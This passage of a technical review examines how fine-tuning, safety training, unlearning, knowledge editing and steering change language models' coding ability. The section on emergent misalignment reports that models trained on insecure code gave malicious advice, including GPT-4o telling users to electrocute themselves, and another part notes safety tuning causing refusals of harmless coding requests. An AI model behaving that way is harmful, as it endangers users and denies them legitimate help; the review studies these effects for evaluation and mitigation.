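Every completion score rose, and ten of the twelve infilling scores fell. On HumanEval-Infilling, for example, the 14B instruct model failed 200 gaps that the base version had filled and filled only 10 that the base version had failed, a loss of 18.4 points with a 95% interval of 15.9 to 20.9 from the paired formula. Results for gaps from the same program may be correlated, but the interval would exclude zero even if the standard error were three times as large. On BigCodeBench, the same model lost 62 problems and gained 123, a net gain of 5.4 points with an interval of 3.0 to 7.7. Averaging the two changes would give a loss of 6.5 points, which understates the loss in autocomplete and hides the gain in writing functions from a description.

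Some of the DeepSeek results are unreliable. For the two smaller models, the published HumanEval-Infilling scores show large losses, but the problem-by-problem counts show gains, so one set must be wrong. For the 33B model on SAFIM, the scores and counts both show a collapse, from 64.3% to 11.0%. The same model's score for filling in single lines of ClassEval barely changed, so results can differ even between two infilling tests.

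Much of the damage may be a change of style. On HumanEval-Infilling, a model fails the test if it fills the gap correctly but then keeps writing. Chang and colleagues read samples of 50 failed answers and found that surplus code caused 10% of the base 7B Qwen model's failures and 48% of the instruct version's. For the 6.7B DeepSeek model, the share was 42% for the base version and 94% for the instruct version.

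Comparing released models has a further weakness. The developers have not published their training data, and the instruct version may have been trained on some test problems that the base version was not. Chang and colleagues therefore also tuned the 7B Qwen base model themselves on two public datasets, one after the other, and tested 12 checkpoints along the way. They did not test the base model on HumanEval or DS-1000 (data-science problems, shown in the last column) because those tests used a chat template.

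| Checkpoint | HumanEval-Infilling | SAFIM | BigCodeBench completion | ClassEval completion | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 71.0 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 35.9 | – | – |
| 5% of first dataset | 72.2 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 | 81.7 | 12.7 |
| All of first dataset | 71.4 | 46.9 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 78.0 | 14.6 |
| 40% of second dataset | 70.5 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 57.1 | 79.3 | 35.6 |
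| 80% of second dataset | 71.3 | 50.9 | 32.3 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 36.9 |
| All of second dataset | 70.1 | 45.3 | 27.9 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 37.9 |

The HumanEval score was identical at the 5% checkpoint and at the end of training. Over the same period, the BigCodeBench completion score fell by ten points and the DS-1000 score tripled. An evaluator who ran only HumanEval would have concluded that the extra training had no effect on coding ability.

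Chang and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the model's ability to follow coding instructions, but in this experiment the gain came almost entirely from DS-1000. The score on the instruction version of BigCodeBench fell slightly, from 36.1% to 33.3%. The infilling losses were much smaller than in the released models. SAFIM scores moved up and down by as much as 13 points between checkpoints, far more than the choice of problems could explain in such a large test. Chang and colleagues report only one training run, so it's unclear whether the dips would occur in the same places with another seed.

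### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used each method, with varied training settings, to train many versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval.

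At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old performance, while the supervised models lost much more. The gap was widest after training on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model learning from its own answers tends to stay close to its original behavior, whereas answers from another source can move it much further away. In their image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the labels to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions.

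That study's main results combine the six benchmarks into one score, so they do not show how much coding contributed to the loss. The supervised models' internal representations of Wikipedia text also changed much more, which suggests that the damage went beyond formatting.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that supervised training has a bad reputation because researchers choose poor settings for it. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) and tested nine kinds of older ability, including coding, measured by HumanEval and MBPP combined. When the new task was tool use, two supervised settings scored only 1.03 points apart on it, but the gentler setting kept 9.27 points more of the old performance. In a separate test with a Llama model trained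 on MMLU questions, one supervised setting matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere.

Changing the settings did not always remove the difference. On US bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning with the best-balanced settings gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on the older tests. A method that trains the model on its own answers, guided by the example answers, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Learning from its own answers therefore seems to give the model some protection against forgetting, but an aggressive learning rate seems to have caused much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons.

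The losses were concentrated in tests where the model has to write something, including programs. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed comparatively stable, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that coding ability survived. The nine-part average can also hide a large coding loss. On chemistry, the best-balanced supervised setting lost only 1.4 points on average, but a coding loss of more than 12 points would produce the same average if the other eight abilities held steady.

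*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a coding model to write solvers for one class of problems, then tested it on HumanEval with greedy decoding. It scored 80.9%, compared with 82.3% for the original model. The paper calls this a statistical tie because the variation was ±0.8 points, but the 1.4-point gap is larger than that, and ±0.8 is too small to include the uncertainty from having only 164 problems. If the two models had different pass/fail results on 5% of the problems, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss would be about 4.3 points. The result makes a collapse in general coding ability unlikely, but it doesn't establish that nothing changed.

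Training can also raise scores on coding tasks outside the training set. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model, on 1,700 agent tasks. Pass@1 improved across six outside benchmarks when the results were pooled (p < 0.001), and on the sets that appeared after the training data was collected (p = 0.004). This gain was intended, since the training targeted coding, and it comes from one training run. If the data for another edit includes agent tasks or code, scores could also rise, so the evaluator should use a two-sided test.

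### The cost of safety tuning

Safety tuning typically trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the resulting loss of other abilities the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this tax as the score on a general test before safety training minus the score after it. A model whose BigCodeBench score fell from 41% to 38% would have an alignment tax of three percentage points.

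The tax may be a particular problem for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason weakened its safety behaviour. Subsequent safety training restored that behaviour but reduced the model's reasoning ability. Hard programming problems also need step-by-step reasoning, so a drop in performance on them would be unsurprising, but an evaluator would have to measure it.

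*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful questions paired with refusals, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA. It measured pass@1 on mathematics, science and coding, and reports that LoRA avoided the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability that can follow safety training. If this holds up, much of that loss comes from how training changes the weights, not from the refusals. A combined result for the three subjects would not show this for coding, which needs its own score and interval.

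Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless programming requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents a method intended to keep coding models safe while they are fine-tuned on harmful code. The experiment tested the models after 300 and 600 training updates, and attacks succeeded less often after 600 in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. At both checkpoints it also ran HumanEval and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Running both is sensible because HumanEval's problems about lists and strings give a model little reason to refuse, so an unchanged HumanEval score would not rule out new refusals in system administration or security work.

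### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training data, as in the models mentioned earlier that gave malicious advice after training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o and other models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Those two datasets served as sham edits and show that training on code was not enough to cause the harm.

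The effect also depends on the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code produced the effect only in the versions specialised for coding.

A model that has become less capable can be mistaken for a malicious one, because a confused answer may also be harmful. Domingues and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. The team also tested each model's science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Averaged over the datasets, two models lost 6.7 and 5.9 points on these tests, while the other six changed by less than two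 points. The model that lost 6.7 points also showed the largest rise in misalignment, so lost ability may explain part of that rise.

None of those three capability tests involves writing a program, so the study cannot show whether insecure-code training made the models worse programmers. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset. Ordinary coding benchmarks would mostly miss security flaws, because unit tests rarely check for them. A model could learn to write exploitable programs and still pass every HumanEval problem. To measure both coding ability and security, an evaluator would need to run coding benchmarks and a vulnerability check on the original model, the insecure-code model and the secure-code control.

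The same distinction affects a proposed remedy. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to let a model learn insecure coding without the wider misalignment. They first fine-tuned the model normally and looked for the main directions in which its activations had changed. They then read the texts that produced extreme values along each direction and picked out those linked to concepts such as crime, violence or secrets. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again while removing those directions from its activations. For a direction v of length one, this means replacing each activation h with

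h′ = h − (h · v)v

so the model can't use that direction while it learns. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

This cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The models could still write insecure code. At the same level of insecure coding, they were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples, so the method did more than limit learning. Removing random directions worked less well. For the Qwen model, the comparisons with these alternatives covered five seeds.

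The code performance that kh4dien and colleagues report is a vulnerability score, which measures how well the model learned to write insecure programs. It shows that the intended edit survived, but not that the model could still solve HumanEval or BigCodeBench problems as well as before. Removing directions during training could itself affect that ability.

### Training settings to record and vary

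The results above mean that a claim about how fine-tuning affects coding is incomplete without the training settings. The learning rate matters most, but readers also need the batch size and the number of passes through the data to work out how many steps the model took. Two passes through 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps with a batch size of 16 and about 156 with a batch size of 128. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with smaller batches generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger ones, without forgetting more.

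An evaluator can see when damage begins by saving checkpoints and running a coding test on each one. The tests are necessary because Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes was a useful warning sign. They also found that severe forgetting began early in training, so stopping early does not reliably prevent it.

For LoRA, the evaluator should record the rank, the scaling factor and the layers that the adapter changes. A low rank does not guarantee a narrow effect. Domingues and colleagues note that even rank-one adapters have produced emergent misalignment. One of their models barely changed after fine-tuning on any dataset, possibly because its unusual architecture let the adapter reach the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. Joshi and colleagues leave low-rank training to future work, so their advice on learning rates may not carry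 over to LoRA unchanged.

Adding general examples to the fine-tuning data can help preserve old skills, but if some of them contain code, they also train the ability that the evaluator wants to use as an unrelated test. The record should include the share of code in the data, the programming languages it covers, and the order of the datasets. Order is included because Chang and colleagues' DS-1000 score hardly moved during the first dataset, then more than doubled within the first fifth of the second.

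Joshi and colleagues suggest a shorter search than testing every combination of settings. It starts with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If the older abilities fall by more than two points, the next run uses a lower rate; otherwise it uses a higher one. The search then tries a larger batch size at the best rate found. When they applied this method to their existing results, it needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found equally good settings for chemistry and tool use and somewhat worse ones for the bar exam. Someone worried about coding could replace the nine-part average with a score from coding tests larger than HumanEval.

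For the seven-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, testing three learning rates with four checkpoints each would take 12 coding evaluations. At less than $10 each, they would cost under $120, excluding training. The evaluator should then measure the side effect on problems not used to choose the setting.

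## What unlearning and knowledge editing do to coding ability

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with an objective that partly rewards it for getting worse at something, so training settings such as the learning rate matter here too. Unlearning also risks making the model worse at more than the forget set, because even an outdated or harmful program consists mostly of ordinary code.

### What each objective protects

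In the formulas below, π is the probability the model being edited gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it. The usual training loss is ℓ = −ln π, which is low when the model predicts the text well. ℓ_F and ℓ_R are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set. Each method adjusts the weights to minimize its own L.

Gradient ascent is the crude method of training in reverse:

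L = −ℓ_F

This L has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a forgotten text from 10% to 1% lowers L by 2.3, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers L by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps lowering L just as strongly after the model has stopped producing the text, and the formula has no term for any other text. A forgotten Python file is full of loops, brackets and indentation, so those become less probable too.

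Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −ℓ_F + ℓ_R

The second term protects code that resembles the retain set, so a retain set of encyclopedia articles does little to protect unrelated Python. A retain set of programs protects it more, but also trains the model on code, which can raise the coding score and offset damage elsewhere.

A KL penalty holds the model near its original predictions instead:

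L = −ℓ_F + λ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The divergence, defined in the section on fine-tuning, is averaged over the next-token predictions on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas ℓ_R depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next in the retain text. The penalty therefore discourages improvements in coding as well as declines, though again only on text like the retain set.

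Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has no retain term. It limits the push on the forget set:

L = −ln σ(−β ln(π/π₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The push to forget a text weakens as the text's probability falls below its original value. With β = 1, the push has dropped to 2% of its starting strength by the time the text is a hundredth as probable as before. Because training nearly stops once the text has become improbable, unrelated code should suffer less than under gradient ascent, but the model may also forget less.

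### Eight unlearning methods on three code models

Liu and colleagues tested these four methods and four others on deprecated functions. They built a benchmark, MUDAPIBench, from 145 pairs of deprecated and current functions in eight Python libraries. To make the prompts, they took real programs that call the current function and cut them off just before the call. They had each model complete each prompt five times and kept the prompt only if at least one completion used the deprecated function. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, this left 81 pairs of functions, with 3,043 prompts for unlearning and almost as many held back for testing.

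They trained every method with LoRA for five passes through the data, then ran HumanEval. The table shows the Qwen results. The middle column is the share of completions on the forget set that still contained the deprecated function.

| Model or method | Deprecated calls | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.53% | 51.83% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.08% | 42.68% |
| Gradient difference | 5.42% | 51.22% |
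| KL penalty | 4.02% | 50.61% |
| NPO | 13.14% | 53.05% |
| SimNPO (NPO without the comparison to the original) | 1.58% | 41.46% |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know") | 10.68% | 46.95% |
| PROD (redistributes probability) | 12.85% | 45.73% |
| Random labels (trains on unrelated answers) | 0.03% | 0.61% |
| AdaLoRA-L (knowledge editing) | 0.80% | 4.26% |

Training on random labels removed almost every deprecated call, but the model could then solve only one of the 164 HumanEval problems. A model that can no longer write programs also stops producing deprecated calls, so a forgetting score means little unless a coding score is reported with it.

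After unlearning with gradient ascent, the model solved 15 fewer problems. Liu and colleagues give only totals, but this drop would be significant under McNemar's test unless the original and edited models got different results on more than about 50 problems. With gradient difference, the edited model solved only one fewer problem than the original. If their results differed on 17 problems, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss would be 4.7 percentage points, so this result alone cannot show that gradient difference is harmless.

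The next table gives the net change in problems solved for all three models. It also gives text similarity, which measures how closely each edited model's completions match the original's on unrelated code.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | StarCoder2-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −15 (55% similar) | −4 (87%) | −1 (60%) |
| Gradient difference | −1 (96%) | −1 (87%) | +1 (83%) |
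| KL penalty | −2 (72%) | −5 (91%) | +2 (72%) |
| NPO | +2 (93%) | 0 (100%) | +4 (90%) |
| SimNPO | −17 (50%) | −13 (83%) | −10 (57%) |
| DPO | −8 (94%) | −6 (93%) | −3 (90%) |
| PROD | −10 (78%) | −3 (82%) | −13 (63%) |
| Random labels | −84 (16%) | −46 (15%) | −70 (43%) |
| AdaLoRA-L | −78 (44%) | −40 (59%) | −94 (45%) |

Across the three models, gradient difference lost a net one result out of 492. If a tenth of the results changed, and the changes in each model were unrelated to those in the others, the upper limit on its average loss would be about 2.5 points. The evidence against SimNPO is stronger across all three models than in any one column, because SimNPO lost at least ten problems in every model. The section on statistics compared two SimNPO models with each other but not with the original model, so it could not have revealed such a loss.

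NPO had the best coding scores but left more than twice as many deprecated calls in the Qwen model as gradient difference did. Stopping any method early could probably reduce its side effects, so for a fair comparison, an evaluator should save checkpoints during training and compare coding scores at the same level of forgetting. Liu and colleagues took most settings from earlier studies and report one result per method and model, so some of the differences may reflect the settings or chance.

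The retain set may explain much of gradient difference's success. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues chose a completion from the original model that contained its most frequent non-deprecated function. The model was thus trained on code it already tended to write, in the same contexts as the unlearning. As with reinforcement learning in the previous section, training on its own answers probably kept the model close to its original behaviour. A retain set written by people might preserve that behaviour less well.

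### When the text changes and the score doesn't

On DeepSeek-Coder, gradient ascent lowered the HumanEval score from 57.32% to 56.71%, a difference of one problem, but the edited model's text on unrelated inputs was only 60% similar to the original model's. An evaluator who ran only HumanEval would probably report no side effect.

To measure this kind of specificity, Liu and colleagues searched 100,000 Python files for code that resembled the forget set but contained neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. They chose the five closest matches to each forget prompt. The original and edited models each completed these inputs without random sampling, and the similarity of two completions was

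1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

This measure does not take into account whether the code works. Suppose the original model writes `return a + b`, which has 12 characters. If the edited model writes `return b + a`, two characters have changed and the similarity is 83%, although the result is the same for ordinary numbers. If it writes `return a - b`, only one character has changed and the similarity is 92%, although the program is wrong.

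The DeepSeek result could therefore mean several things. The edited model may write equally good code in a different way. It may have become worse at using libraries such as PyTorch and SciPy, which most of the forget set involves but HumanEval does not test. Or it may have become slightly worse at everything, but by too little to detect with HumanEval's 164 problems.

Running the changed completions would help distinguish these possibilities. Liu and colleagues did not do this because writing tests for more than 15,000 cases would have taken too much work. A random sample would need fewer tests. If an edit changed the test results on a fifth of 200 unrelated inputs, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about nine percentage points. BigCodeBench would be a useful addition because it tests library use and already has unit tests.

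A change in the generated code isn't necessarily harmful if the new code works as often as the old. It matters more to a company that has checked the original model's output for security flaws or speed, because those checks may no longer apply. A low similarity score is best treated as a reason for more testing and reported separately from the pass rate.

High text similarity doesn't guarantee that coding ability is preserved either. DPO kept the text at least 90% similar in all three models but lost a net 17 HumanEval results, whereas NPO, whose similarity scores were about the same or higher, gained six. DPO may have taught the models to answer "I don't know" or to write prose instead of code. Reading the failed answers would show whether that happened.

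Liu and colleagues also checked whether the edited model called the same library functions as the original on unrelated inputs. The Qwen model trained on random labels scored 50% on this measure, although it could barely program. Scores therefore seem to be informative only above about 50%, which makes gradient ascent's 57% on DeepSeek-Coder look much worse. Running the original model a second time would show the highest score to expect from an edited model, since batching and rounding can change completions without any edit.

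### Knowledge editing on a large scale

AdaLoRA-L addresses the same problem by teaching the model to use the replacement function. It uses gradients to find the layers most involved in a particular function call and changes only those layers. On the forget set, the share of Qwen's completions containing the replacement function rose from 19.61% to 88.01%.

The edits removed most or all of each model's measured coding ability. The number of HumanEval problems solved fell from 85 to 7 for Qwen, from 52 to 12 for StarCoder2, and from 94 to none for DeepSeek-Coder. These losses are too large to plausibly be noise. Even an edit confined to a few layers evidently has wider effects, because the model also uses those layers to write other code.

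The models also mostly stopped using alternatives that had worked before. In one example, a program had to check whether an object had reached its goal. The original model's five completions used several approaches, including `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`. After the edit, all five completions called `torch.linalg.norm`, the official replacement for the deprecated function. On average, only 4.5% of the other functions a model had originally used for a prompt reappeared after the edit.

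This result comes from using one editing method to teach a model thousands of examples. It doesn't show what happens when someone uses ROME to correct a single fact, which changes the weights far less. To find out how many edits a model can take before its coding ability drops, an evaluator could run the coding tests after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits. Repeating the series with sham edits, which target answers the model already gives, would show how much of any damage comes from the editing procedure itself.

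Near-zero HumanEval scores also don't identify the cause of the failure. The edited models may have lost the ability to program, or they may have been inserting library calls into problems that didn't need them. The models would be equally useless to users either way, but the second fault might be easier to fix.

### Methods designed to spare code

Two other groups designed unlearning methods to remove particular text while leaving the surrounding code alone. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeEraser, which makes a model forget passwords, email addresses and other private data memorised from public code. After a scanning program locates the private text, CodeEraser applies gradient ascent to it and ordinary training to the surrounding code, with an additional KL penalty. For the line `password = 'ABC'`, it trains the model to forget `ABC` and retain the rest.

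For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Chu and colleagues report that CodeEraser retained 99.99% of the model's coding performance. That figure averages three ratios:

| HumanEval measure | Original | After CodeEraser | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 61.07% | 61.65% | 100.9% |
| pass@5 | 73.61% | 73.41% | 99.7% |
| pass@10 | 77.23% | 76.69% | 99.3% |

A small gain in pass@1 cancels small losses in the other two. HumanEval can't measure changes anywhere near as small as the hundredth of a percentage point implied by the 99.99% figure. Under the assumptions used earlier for ten answers per problem, its 164 problems could rule out only losses of about four points or more. The test could distinguish CodeEraser from plain gradient ascent, which lowered pass@1 to 40.67%, but it could easily have missed a two-point loss.

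Ratios are even less informative for weak models. After unlearning with CodeEraser, CodeParrot, an older model, retained only 88.96% of its performance. But its pass@1 fell from 4.34% to 3.86%, a difference of less than one problem out of 164. The tests don't show that CodeParrot suffered serious damage or that Qwen suffered none, although the percentages alone suggest both.

The edit was also small. Each run removed private data from 32 code samples, and Chu and colleagues averaged five runs with different samples. When they removed 256 or 512 samples from CodeParrot, its pass@5 and pass@10 fell noticeably. They also considered HumanEval performance when they chose the learning rate and other settings, so the reported retention may be slightly too high. A second coding benchmark not used for those choices would be a fairer test.

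*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses PROD, which trains the model to match a new set of next-token probabilities. Suppose the original model gives the token to be forgotten a probability of 60% and four alternatives 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%. PROD removes the first token and rescales the others to 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. It then keeps the most probable tokens until they total at least 80%, which drops the last one, and rescales again to about 56%, 28% and 17%. These targets are fixed, so training has a definite end point, and the replacement tokens are the original model's most probable alternatives.

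PROD's evaluation covered copyrighted files, insecure code and deprecated functions, with CodeLlama-7B used for the main comparison. On all three tasks, PROD balanced forgetting and HumanEval performance better than gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and a fourth method. The results are averages over five training seeds for each model. This reduces the noise from training, but all the trained models were tested on the same 164 HumanEval problems, with one greedy answer to each.

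Their summary measure also doesn't show how large the side effect is. It reports how often one method beats another on forgetting or coding without doing worse on either, so a method that solves one more problem gets the same credit as one that solves 50 more. To judge the side effect, a reader needs the HumanEval scores before and after the edit at a stated level of forgetting.

PROD did worse in Liu and colleagues' test, losing 10, 3 and 13 problems on the three models. On Qwen and StarCoder2 it also left more deprecated calls than gradient difference did. PROD has no retain set, while gradient difference had one made for the task, so the test may compare the complete recipes more fairly than it compares the two formulas.

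### Why the same method gives different results

How much gradient ascent harms coding ability varies widely between these studies. According to the conference version of the PROD paper by Jiang and colleagues, gradient ascent and the three other existing methods brought HumanEval scores close to zero when they made models forget the copyrighted files most thoroughly. The models refused to write code, repeated the same tokens or produced broken syntax. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models kept between 82% and 99% of their original score after gradient ascent, depending on the model.

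The forget sets differed greatly. Jiang and colleagues removed 100 entire files, while Liu and colleagues removed short completions that contained a particular call. Jiang and colleagues also chose each method's learning rate for how well it made the model forget, without considering coding ability. Chu and colleagues stopped training once the model's memorization of the private data fell to the level for text it had never seen. A high learning rate and a late stopping point would probably both increase the damage to coding ability.

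The value of β may also affect whether NPO harms coding ability. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 and saw no loss. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value, NPO's push to make the forgotten text less likely keeps 77% of its starting strength even when the text is a hundredth as probable as before, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so β may not explain the different results.

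A retain set can also distort the coding test when both come from the same benchmarks. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, made three code models forget the personal details of 500 fictional people. They drew their retain set from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBXP and LiveBench, trained on 90% of the samples and measured coding ability on the other 10%. They report that the models retained over 91% of their coding performance on average.

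Gradient difference therefore trained the models on problems very similar to those in the test. The KL method did so indirectly, because it kept the edited model close to a version fine-tuned on the retain set, not to the original. MBXP also repeats problems in several programming languages. Unless the split kept all versions of a problem together, a model could have trained on a problem in Java and been tested on it in Python. The 91% may therefore overstate how much coding ability survived. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the retain set from ordinary repositories and checking that it contains no benchmark problems. They can also test a sham edit that uses the same retain set with a harmless forget set.

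### When the target is knowledge of cyber-attacks

Unlike passwords, knowledge of cyber-attacks is hard to separate from general coding knowledge. A program that scans a network for weaknesses opens connections, handles errors and reads replies, just as a harmless monitoring tool does. Analysing malicious software requires the same understanding of memory and machine code as writing a compiler. Removing the attack knowledge could therefore weaken a model's ordinary programming ability, especially in low-level languages and networking.

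The WMDP benchmark includes 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. After Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, its score on these questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within MMLU, however, the model did much worse on computer security, while its score on college computer science held up better, which suggests that RMU also damaged knowledge closely related to what it targeted.

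MMLU has only 100 questions on college computer science, so a loss of several points there could go unnoticed. The training data is also a concern. RMU disturbed the model's activations on a cybersecurity forget set taken from GitHub, while the retain set was Wikipedia text, with no code to help keep those activations stable. Testing whether this harmed Zephyr's programming requires a coding benchmark.

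Jiang and colleagues' insecure-code experiment comes closer, because they measured HumanEval performance after the edit. They used 1,916 examples of vulnerable code covering 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. They wanted to stop the model from writing vulnerable programs by accident, not to remove its knowledge of how to attack them. But the code to be forgotten and the code to be kept overlap in a similar way, since a vulnerable database query may differ from a safe one by only a few characters. PROD again gave the best balance among the methods they tested. However, HumanEval tests only short Python functions, so it would not reveal a loss of skill in C or network programming, where an edit aimed at cyber-attacks is most likely to do harm.

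A better test would compare the edited model's scores on two sets of harmless problems that the original model solves equally often. One set would need skills that attackers also use, such as parsing binary files, managing memory, handling network connections and checking logins. The other would need unrelated skills, such as sorting records or formatting dates. If both scores fall equally, the edit has probably caused general damage. If only the first falls, the edit has damaged skills that harmless code shares with attacks.

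Detecting that scores fell more on one set than on the other takes more problems than detecting a fall on one set. If each set has 200 problems and the edit changes the result on 10% of them, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the change in each score and about 3.2 points for the difference between the changes. The score on the first set would have to fall at least 6.2 points more than the score on the second for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 800 problems in each set, 3.1 points would be enough.

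A sham edit could remove knowledge of a harmless programming subject, such as image processing, using a forget set the same size as the cyber edit's. If the cyber edit reduces coding ability more than the sham edit does, particularly on the networking and memory problems, its overlap with general coding knowledge is probably the cause.

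## What steering does to coding ability

Steering disturbs the model's activations at every token of the answer, and a program can contain hundreds of tokens. Fine-tuning and unlearning differ in that they change the weights once.

### From contrasting examples to a steered program

A steering vector is usually a difference between average activations, as explained earlier. For N pairs of answers that share a prompt, one terse and one rambling, it is

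v = (1/N) Σ (x⁺ − x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations at the chosen layer for the terse and the rambling answer. The topic is the same in both members of a pair, so it largely cancels out and leaves the difference in brevity. During generation, the software replaces the activation x at that layer with

x′ = x + αv

and the later layers compute the next token from x′. The formula adds the same vector whether the model is choosing an adjective or deciding where to close a bracket.

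One wrong token can break a program. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake. It would then spoil 0.1% of one-token multiple-choice answers but 18% of 200-token programs. At 1% per token, 87% of the programs would fail. Steering's effects can also build up, because the model uses its earlier activations as it writes, and steering has altered those too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which one kind of steering vector made text less fluent when researchers applied it over several generation steps.

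Much of a program is predictable, which should protect it from weak steering. Suppose the correct token's raw score is 5 higher than its only rival's, which gives the rival a 0.7% chance at temperature 1. If steering cuts the lead to 4, the rival's chance rises to 1.8%. Greedy decoding would still pick the correct token every time. With sampling, the model would get all 20 such choices in a program right 70% of the time instead of 87%. A test that uses greedy decoding can therefore miss harm that users would notice at their usual temperature.

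### Layer, coefficient and token positions

The best layer for steering depends on the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering at every layer of four chat models for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Steering worked best 35% to 52% of the way through the network in two Llama models and a Mistral model, and 63% to 70% of the way through in a Qwen model.

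Steering at the layer that changes the target behaviour most may harm code more than steering at another layer. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) ranked the 18 layers of a small Gemma model by the code it produced when steered at each. Layer 3 came second for valid syntax, while layer 4 came fourteenth. The ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the comparison used only a tenth of each dataset, but the results are a reason to test several layers.

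Coefficients are hard to compare between studies because a value of 1 has no standard meaning. For Raj, it adds a vector of the average length for that layer. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), it moves the activations by about one standard deviation. Raj also reports a relative strength that allows comparisons across layers and models:

η = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of x)

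If v has length 8, α is 1.5 and the activations at that layer typically have length 60, then η is 0.2.

Steering can start with the prompt or the answer, and it can also skip some tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares ordinary steering with two selective methods. Both selective methods measure how far each token's activation already points towards the desired behaviour and change only the activations that fall below a threshold. One moves them to a fixed target value, and the other reflects them across the threshold. Selective steering might leave most tokens in a program unsteered, but the paper did not use a dedicated coding benchmark.

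### The strongest setting within a loss budget

Most steering studies look for the setting with the largest effect on the target behaviour. Raj looked for the largest effect at an acceptable cost. After choosing a layer for each behaviour, he tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2, including zero. He measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). A coefficient was acceptable if, on every test,

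lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

where ε is the loss budget. This is a non-inferiority test with the budget as its margin. Raj picked the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, then froze it and tested it on new questions. A setting survived if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three capability tests stayed within the budget.

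Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases for each budget.

| Loss budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
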